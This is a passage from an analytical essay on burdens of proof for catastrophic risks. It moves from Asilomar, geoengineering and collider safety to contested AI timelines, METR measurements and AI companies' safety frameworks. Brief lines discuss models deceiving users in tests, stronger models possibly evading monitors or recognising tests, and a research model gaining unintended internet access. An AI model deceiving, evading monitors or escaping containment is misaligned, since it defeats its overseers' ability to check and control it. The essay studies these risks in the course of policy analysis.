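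Some scholars think these rules are the wrong thing to take from Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any particular rule. This is persuasive as history, since later meetings copied the format much more than the table of containment levels. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with calls to ban the editing of human embryos, adds that Berg and his colleagues acted partly because they feared that a public debate would bring crippling restrictions. But graded limits don't depend on self-government. The Cambridge council made them law, and NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke them. Self-government without such limits did worse in the H5N1 dispute, where the researchers decided when their own pause should end.

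Schäfer and Low (2014), in *Asilomar moments*, raise a harder objection by comparing recombinant DNA with solar geoengineering. They argue that the recombinant DNA debate narrowed to technical risks, while the geoengineering debate has widened to include social, political and ethical questions. They conclude that even a field test with negligible physical effects needs more oversight than peer review and an environmental assessment. The SCoPEx case supports this conclusion. A scale based on physical danger would have put its planned release of two kilograms of chalk in the lowest class, but the Saami Council would still have objected.

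A graded scheme could still be useful for geoengineering. Regulators could grade experiments by how far they commit people to later use, and require more consultation for the higher grades. But while biologists could test whether E. coli K-12 survives in a mouse, nobody has a comparable test for whether a balloon flight makes a global programme more likely. These limits might never loosen, because no result would clearly justify loosening them.

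### Bans with an exception for research

The London rule forbids large-scale ocean fertilisation but allows research, and people on both sides can apply most of it. It clearly separates LOHAFEX from the iron release off Haida Gwaii. But the company behind that release ignored the rule, and the binding amendment is still not in force. The rule can stop a research institute or a firm that depends on permits, but it can't stop someone who is willing to sail without a permit.

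The biodiversity convention's 2010 decision X/33 is harder to apply because it does not specify a judge. A geoengineering conference at Asilomar in March of that year, nicknamed "Asilomar 2.0", did little to fill this gap. The nearly 200 experts who met there recommended promoting collective benefit and involving the public, among other things, but Greely found no explicit call for a moratorium. A scientist could not have used the recommendations to decide whether to launch a balloon, whereas a biologist in 1975 could look up an experiment's class and the barriers it needed.

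An exception for research makes sense only if research is much less dangerous than full-scale use. Adding 20 tonnes of iron sulphate to the South Atlantic meets that condition, but engineering a virus to spread through the air does not, because the experiment itself creates the danger.

### An acceptable risk fixed beforehand

No authority in these cases set a maximum probability of catastrophe before a project began, so Kent's proposal remains untried. Posner's cost-benefit analysis of RHIC came closest, but he did it after the machine had started.

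*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book *Catastrophe*, shows how easily Posner's result changes with his assumptions. He calculated a net loss of $100 million for the project, assuming benefits of $250 million a year and a total cost of $500 million for the risk. If he had used the supernova argument's bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the risk would have cost only $10 million and the project would have come out about $390 million ahead. If the benefits were $200 million a year, the project would not have been worth building even with no risk.

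Parson expects people to construct such figures mostly to justify decisions they have already made on other grounds. He thinks the real disagreement is about whether a society should value prudence more than the pursuit of knowledge. This is a strong argument against settling the question with a cost-benefit calculation, but a weaker one against a limit fixed in advance, because nobody could adjust that limit to fit the result.

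But the rule would have to specify what evidence counts as well as set a limit. Even with a limit, Brookhaven's panel would have had to choose which collisions on the Moon to count, and its bound depended heavily on that choice. Deciding what evidence counts is easier for a technology with a record of failures. In 1997 a federal court in Hawaii used estimated costs and probabilities when it refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. Engineers had some data from past rocket failures, but the court had no agreed limit to apply.

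### Assessors who do not belong to the project

Independent assessment has been tried only partially. The Cambridge board is the most encouraging case, because outsiders examined the evidence for months and still let the work proceed. Gryphon's analysts also came from outside the laboratories, but they did not estimate the absolute risk. The American board created in July 2026 may become the best test, since its members must have no conflicts of interest. It has no public record yet.

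Kapusta defended Brookhaven's panel against Posner's complaint that its members wanted the experiment to go ahead. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and its two theorists had never written a paper together before. He added that physicists relish attacking one another's work. This shows that the four members were independent of one another, which gives some protection against careless reasoning, but all four could still have wanted the collider to run.

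Reviewers from within a field can also miss simple mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because four engineering reviews had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed it. Outsiders might have missed it too, so a better safeguard may be to assign someone to look for flaws. Francesco Calogero suggested this in 2000, when he proposed a "red team" to try to prove that RHIC was dangerous. Neither Brookhaven nor CERN appointed one. Plaga did this work for the LHC uninvited, and part of his criticism went unanswered.

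### Posner's review board

Posner's 2004 remedy went further than any of these. He wanted Congress to consider a law requiring a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board to review every research project in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The law would have forbidden any project that the board found to pose "an undue risk to human survival", but Congress never created the board.

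On paper, the proposed American board would pass the fourth test more clearly than any body that reviewed the colliders, because it could block an experiment. The US biosecurity board could only advise, and CERN's safety group reported to CERN. The proposed board would do less well on the first test, since "undue" is no more precise than "unacceptably high". It would also have had no power over the LHC. Its members would need to understand the physics without depending on physicists. Posner hoped that law schools would train more lawyers to be comfortable with science, but those lawyers would still have to rely on specialists for the calculations.

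In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff asked how Posner can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how large they are. This objection undermines Posner's confidence more than the case for the board, which could be useful precisely because the size of the risks is unknown. Fischhoff also described a cynic's view of such institutions, in which scientists favour "courts" where they judge their own disputes by the methods they know best, and the Bevalac committee fits that description well.

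A later proposal, in Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), relies on existing agencies. Livermore argues that American cost-benefit review has largely neglected catastrophic risks, mainly for procedural reasons, and that institutional reform matters more than better methods. Parson's calculations suggest otherwise for colliders, where the method gives unstable answers. Livermore's diagnosis is more plausible for hazards with better data.

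### Why some disputes were easier

How well the rules worked in each dispute also depended on what natural evidence was available. Collider physicists could use evidence from natural cosmic-ray collisions. The Pinatubo eruption provided similar evidence about the cooling effect of aerosols, but little about the effects of a programme lasting decades. Mirror bacteria have no natural counterpart, which is one reason the case for caution depends so heavily on theory.

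Safe small-scale tests helped even more, because their results could change a decision. Researchers could feed the E. coli strain K-12 to mice, and regulators could then relax the rules for that strain. LOHAFEX, an ocean fertilisation experiment, could show that little carbon sank. But a small aerosol release cannot show whether governments would keep a programme going, and a collider running at low energy may not reach the energy at which a danger appears.

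The size and unity of the field mattered too. In 1974 eleven scientists asked for a halt, and nearly everyone able to do the experiments complied. By 2014 the virologists and their critics had formed rival groups, and the government imposed the pause. Parson adds that colliders are so large and expensive that public authorities can easily stop them, whereas the knowledge needed to alter pathogens is too widely dispersed to control. CERN's member governments had that power, but nobody gave them a standard for when to use it.

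Measurable benefits make p* easier to argue about. Defenders of particle physics generally concede that it has no financial return, and Posner noticed that this helps them, because critics then have no figure to set against the costs. Gain-of-function researchers claimed practical benefits, so they had to defend their work against safer alternatives. Recombinant DNA soon produced insulin, a concrete example of what a longer halt would have delayed.

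*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts a meeting at Asilomar before the moratorium, where Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would use up grant money and slow the search for a way to control cancer. Black thought that researchers who believed in that goal should accept some risk. Graded limits partly met his concern, because most of the deferred work could resume within a year. For the colliders, a year's wait would have meant losing little except money and time. In geoengineering, where warming continues during any delay, the two sides can't agree that waiting is the cautious choice.

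Recombinant DNA research was a small field with early benefits, its hazards could be tested safely, and they proved modest. Graded limits may have succeeded partly for these reasons. Nobody has yet tried them on a technology with many competing developers and dangers that grow as the evidence comes in.

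## Contested AI timelines: who has to prove how soon

AI is a technology of that kind, but its timing is uncertain, which was hardly an issue in the earlier cases. Nobody knows when AI will be able to do the work of the best human scientists, whereas Brookhaven's collider had a start date. Serious estimates run from next year to the 2040s. People who disagree about the date often argue about the danger and the remedy at the same time, as if one answer would settle all three questions.

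### Three claims, each with its own burden

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. It is separate from the claims that AI would then be dangerous and that a particular measure, such as a pause, would reduce the danger.

Let a be the chance that AI reaches the capability within some period, and d the chance that it then causes a catastrophe if nobody takes extra precautions. Let m be the share of that risk that the measure would remove. If the measure costs C and the catastrophe would cost H, the measure is worth taking when

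a × d × m × H > C.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives in time (a), a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe (d), and a 50% chance that the measure would prevent that catastrophe (m). The measure then removes a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. Proving that the AI is certain to arrive in time doubles this to 5%, but shows nothing about d or m. A short timeline can also reduce m, because a measure that takes ten years to work does little about a danger that arrives in two.

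The evidence for the three claims also comes from different people. Forecasters can supply the measurements and methods behind a date. AI companies hold much of the evidence about d, which is a good reason to give them the burden of production on safety. Whoever proposes a measure should explain how it would work, including what happens in countries that don't adopt it.

### Price's case against dismissing the risk

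In the October 2023 version of his essay, Price criticises an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so people who want to dismiss the worry have to be extremely confident. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude limit on acceptable risk. Applied to the world's eight billion people, that limit would allow 800 expected deaths, close to the 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used to illustrate the problem with the LHC.

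Some people find the asymmetry unfair. Price replies that unequal burdens of proof are justified when one error would be worse than the other, as in a criminal trial. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Price thinks regulators have to deal with both, since decisions made now may limit what people can do later. He accepts that leading researchers are on both sides, but asks whether those who dismiss the risk have realistically estimated their own chance of being wrong.

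This is a strong argument about the burden of production, because looking into a warning costs little and should be easy to justify. It is a weaker argument for restrictions, because stopping an industry costs far more than studying it, and Price does not say how strong the evidence for restrictions would have to be.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses another way to shift the burden in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. The approach is to assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent this, so anyone confident of survival has to say what they expect to save us. But Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would then lead to a ban. Each new model may add so little risk that it falls below any threshold for precaution, even if all the models together do not, and the principle does not specify whether to judge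 them singly or together. For example, if 1,000 releases each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk would be about 1%.

### The case against using risk estimates in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on the forecaster. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

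Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases, and no comparable theory connects AI research to extinction, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

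A good track record is almost no evidence that a forecaster judges rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give any event less than a 1% chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster was better.

They conclude that the "burden of evidence" is asymmetric and falls on people who want to restrict freedom on the basis of high risk estimates. In addition to their statistical reasons, they argue that a democratic state should not limit what people may do because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

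At $10 million per life, the loss of eight billion people would come to $80 quadrillion. Even at the forecasting specialists' probability of 0.38%, the expected loss would be about $300 trillion, more than two years of the world's output. Anyone who trusted that probability could justify almost any restriction that worked. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that an estimate with such consequences needs a better foundation than intuition.

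But Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if the risks are so uncertain. The reader also asked why they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but don't require those policies to help if the risk is high. Both questions are difficult to answer. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they prefer making society more resilient to restricting the technology. If they are right, there will be more time to respond to problems, but slow adoption in the wider economy is less reassuring about what an AI company might do with its own models.

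In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea that AI will improve itself so quickly that it soon becomes far more intelligent than people. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim about growth, so its defenders bear a heavy burden of proof. He expects diminishing returns because good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, because any one input can hold up research that needs several.

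Thorstad's demand is fair because evidence can strengthen or weaken a claim about how fast research speeds up. But not every warning about AI needs to meet it, since systems that improve steadily could also cause a catastrophe.

Price and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. Price objects to dismissing the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI because of it. An official could agree with both by investigating the warning thoroughly and asking for strong evidence before imposing a ban. The two positions conflict when the investigation is over and the evidence is still inconclusive.

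### Arguing about priors

Some people in these debates would stop arguing about burdens and have each side state and defend its prior, the probability it starts with before looking at the particular evidence. Someone who puts the burden on those who want a pause may be treating AI like earlier new technologies, most of which turned out well, while someone who says the opposite may be treating it like an approaching asteroid. If both said so, they could discuss which comparison fits better.

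This would improve many arguments, because people often end a conversation by saying "the burden is on you." It would be less useful to an official who has to decide by a deadline. If one side's prior is 1%, the other's is 40%, and neither can persuade the other, the official still needs either their own probability or a rule for what happens when the sides disagree, which is a burden of proof.

### How long timelines became short

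In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim that required strong evidence. Toner cites a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky was still arguing that transformative AI within a few decades was a less extraordinary claim than people assumed.

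Toner found that by 2025, predictions from industry leaders and traditional sceptics mostly fell between three and twenty years away. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* illustrates the remaining disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put his median date for automating all remote work at 2045. In a large 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this survey, partly because the researchers who chose to respond may not be typical.

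The change affects who has to prove what. When sceptics thought advanced AI was a century away, they could call preparation a waste of time. Someone who expects it in 20 years can still oppose a pause, but would struggle to argue against starting research on safeguards. A shift in opinion is only indirect evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, though, because experts who watch the same charts and talk to one another can all make the same mistake.

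### What METR measured

The most influential of those charts comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

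Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The small difference from 3.6 months is not surprising, since the tasks have changed. Over longer periods, the growth rate matters much more. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for five years, they would reach about 1,400 working years. At the seven-month rate METR originally reported for 2019 to 2025, they would reach about five. Few people would take the larger number literally, but it shows that a chart covering a few years is weak evidence about the next five.

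The recent growth does not seem to be a statistical artefact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

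It is harder to say how much better a model with twice the time horizon is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no known scale of AI ability has equal steps, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the chosen measure.

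### From test tasks to real work

METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, which is the kind of task companies can most easily train models on. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at tasks that require judgment too, and newer models are "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

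Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam then compares the inferred horizon of 26.7 hours for September's strongest models with internal figures that work out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The first comparison is fairer because it uses the same models on both sides. Critics told Naam that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be ahead.

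A 30-fold gap is less decisive than it sounds, because at a doubling every 3.6 months it amounts to about a year and a half of progress. The gap would matter far more if the real-work horizon were growing more slowly. Naam finds that it did grow much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October, but four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

None of these measurements provides an estimate of d or m. A model's ability to complete a week's programming does not show whether it will follow its instructions faithfully. Time horizons are an incomplete guide even to dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

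### The evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a different kind of evidence, from an investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

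In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress may be more significant than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so software research would have to move perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, speeding up the research two to three times requires speeding up the labour four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra's estimate depends on a simple economic model, and self-reports of productivity are often too generous, but the two figures are close.

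In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson considers the report strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. A doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Thorstad's objection therefore places a lighter burden on his opponents than it did in 2024, though they haven't fully met it.

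Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. CERN's critics could at least examine Giddings and Mangano's calculations, but here a company holds facts that both sides need. It would be unreasonable to count the missing evidence against either side.

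### How earlier forecasts have fared

The best-known warning about short timelines is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In the scenario, an AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low. The group graded its own predictions, but it published the data behind the grades.

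In 2026 the group erred in the other direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November METR's report implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November. That figure comes from different tasks, so it is not a clean test, but the January prediction now looks better than the retraction.

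Sceptics have also made inaccurate forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasting specialists' median date for an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were less worried about extinction than the experts and were also further off about this capability, but that does not show they were wrong about extinction.

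Other sceptical forecasts are still unresolved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, because many uncertain events would all have to happen first. Multiplying many probabilities can produce a very small number even when each looks moderate, and the method is vulnerable to flaws in the argument itself. If their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of transformative AI by 2043 would be 20% in that case, the overall probability is nearly 3%, about three times their 1% limit.

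Neither side has forecast accurately enough for an official to simply adopt its predictions. Both sides' errors are large compared with the few years in which a decision might matter.

### An example with five-year safeguards

Suppose that adequate safeguards for very capable AI take five years to build. One forecaster gives a 10% chance that the AI will arrive before the safeguards are ready, and another gives 50%. Both agree that an early arrival would cause a harm of H, and that holding back development until the safeguards are ready would prevent this harm but cause a loss of C. Holding back is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival exceeds C / H.

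| C / H | Forecaster at 10% | Forecaster at 50% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Hold back | Hold back | They agree |
| Between 10% and 50% | Proceed | Hold back | The burden of proof decides |
| Above 50% | Proceed | Proceed | They agree |

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of early arrival at 10% and another puts it at 50%. If H, the harm a delay would prevent in that case, is $10 trillion, both would accept a delay costing less than $1 trillion and reject one costing more than $5 trillion. A delay costing $2.5 trillion is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 25%, which the forecasters dispute. Development therefore continues if those who want the delay have to prove that the chance is that high, and waits if the developers have to prove that it isn't. An official who averaged the forecasts would get 30% and choose the delay, but averaging gives the two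 forecasters equal weight, which one of them will probably dispute.

Including the other two claims lowers the range. Suppose H is now the full harm from a catastrophe, early arrival leads to one only a tenth of the time, and holding back prevents half of those. The limits then fall from 10% and 50% to 0.5% and 2.5%. The two forecasters still differ by a factor of five, but disagreements about d can be much larger. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk spanned a factor of nearly 50, so agreement on the date would often leave most of the dispute unresolved.

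Starting work on the safeguards is a separate decision. Starting now instead of next year helps if the AI arrives in the sixth year, because only the earlier start would finish in time. If each forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance, the first puts the chance of arrival that year at about 2% and the second at about 6.5%. In the simpler example, where early arrival always causes H, both should start now despite their disagreement about timelines if the extra cost is below about 2% of H, which is about $190 billion when H is $10 trillion.

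### What the earlier cases suggest

Collider physicists could point to billions of years of natural collisions. There is no comparable natural record of machines more capable than people, so even an AI company that wanted to offer a risk bound like those for Brookhaven's collider could not. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

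AI researchers have an advantage over physicists because their systems fail in small ways first. A model that deceives its users in a test provides evidence without destroying anything, as a mouse infected with polyoma did. But testing a model too weak to evade its monitors does not show whether a stronger one would, and a stronger one might recognise the test. Good results for one model are therefore weaker evidence about a stronger model than the tests on *E. coli* K-12 were about later experiments with the same strain.

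Delay can also do harm, as it did in geoengineering. If AI speeds up medical research, some people will die waiting for treatments. Rivals may not wait, which lowers m. Suppose a company stops alone, its competitors reach the same capability a few months later, and the pause prevents only 5% of the harm. In the simpler example, even the forecaster who gives 50% would then accept a loss of at most 2.5% of H. An agreement among all the leading companies and countries would have a much larger m and justify a greater loss, but someone has to show that the agreement would hold.

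### Testing a current forecast against the two-stage rule

Under the rule in the German collider order, an objector must give a coherent and checkable account of the danger before anyone else has to rule it out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer a good test of this rule in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

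To meet a burden of production on the date, a forecast should define the event, give a probability and a period, explain the method, identify the data and respond to contrary evidence. Lifland and colleagues do most of this. Their milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They use several methods, and most give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. They also admit that their earlier model failed and discuss possible reasons.

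The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecast more than any other source, and much of that report's evidence is secret. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3 times, much of the surprise disappears. The definition also depends on what a company would prefer, which may be hard for outsiders to establish. Still, the forecast is enough for a burden of production, because critics can see which assumptions to attack and can respond with data such as Naam's from OpenAI and Google.

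The same post gives much less support for the other two claims. It asserts that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely bad. To pass the first stage on danger, an objector would need to explain how the misalignment would arise, why tests would miss it, and how it would lead from a research laboratory to a catastrophe. The group's longer scenarios attempt to explain this. On the remedy, the post warns that China could probably steal the training methods. That is a reason not to create them, but also to doubt that a pause in one country would be enough. A proposal for a pause should specify who would join, how they would check compliance, and what finding would end it.

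A sceptical forecast should meet the same requirements. Anyone who predicts that AI progress will soon level off should give a cause, a date and some observation that would count against the prediction. Saying that technology forecasts are usually wrong is no better than the general distrust of physics that the German judges rejected.

The German rule was designed for a danger that nobody could safely observe in advance, but people will be able to check the claim about 2027 within about a year. If AI companies still depend on their human researchers at the start of 2028, the forecast will have failed and its makers should lose credibility. But if the forecast is right, an official who waited for confirmation will have lost one of the five years that the safeguards in the example need.

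## Where AI companies and laws have placed the burden

AI companies have to decide whether to release each new model while the evidence about its dangers is incomplete. In 2025 several of them began to treat doubt about whether a model would help novices develop biological weapons as a reason for precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that companies added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule out this danger.

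### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make or obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic decided that it could no longer clearly show the model was below the policy's threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not concluded that the model had passed it. It therefore added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened security against theft of the model.

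OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 Thinking in August. Its threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that either model met that threshold, but it applied the safeguards for models that did. That December, Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported that the company was making the same assumption about new models while strengthening its cybersecurity work.

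The "cannot rule out" rule reverses the burden of proof. It requires safeguards when a test is inconclusive, whereas a company that adds safeguards only when tests show a dangerous capability would add none.

The companies could accept this fairly easily because the safeguards were cheap compared with the harm. Suppose safeguards costing $100 million would prevent an attack that kills ten million people, a loss of $100 trillion at $10 million per life. They would be worthwhile if the chance of such an attack were above 1 in a million. If the only effective precaution were to withhold the model, at a cost of $10 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 10,000. A company that adds filters because it is unsure of the risk has therefore not committed itself to withholding a model for the same reason.

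### Who sets the thresholds and who judges

The companies write the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Staff who want to release a model therefore bear a burden of persuasion, but the people they have to persuade work for the same company, and the framework sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently".

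Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that such policies provide security rather than safety. Under the international standard he cites, a product is safe when society tolerates its remaining risk. The companies instead check whether a model stays within limits they set themselves. Meta, for example, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal accepts that the limits can still reduce harm. His criticism is strongest where the company gains from the release and outsiders would bear most of the loss.

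Companies can also change these limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies typically include conditions for halting development and procedures for revising the policy. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and check that the change did not meaningfully raise overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and began separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

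Both changes have a rationale, since one company's restraint removes little of the risk if its rivals continue. But every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, no company bears the burden of proof when competition makes it most useful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold may be a sensible response to better knowledge, as it was for recombinant DNA. Revising one that a company's models are approaching is more worrying, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or is just loosening a limit it would otherwise reach.

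### From release to training

In 2026 OpenAI began to apply its burden of proof earlier, while models were still in development. A model can do harm before release if it escapes from a test or misbehaves while staff are using it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company plans no release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and was rewriting safety rules it admitted were outdated.

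By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model the company had placed at that level.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses show that a company will sometimes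 accept a real setback to its work while it is in doubt. But OpenAI decided when to begin and end them, much as the influenza researchers did with theirs in 2012.

### What a safety case has to contain

OpenAI's November arrangements include safety cases, which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case contains a claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe if our staff use it under these conditions", and evidence, such as test results and records of past use. It also contains an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim and what would have to go wrong for the claim to be false. The builder writes the safety case, and so bears the burden of persuasion.

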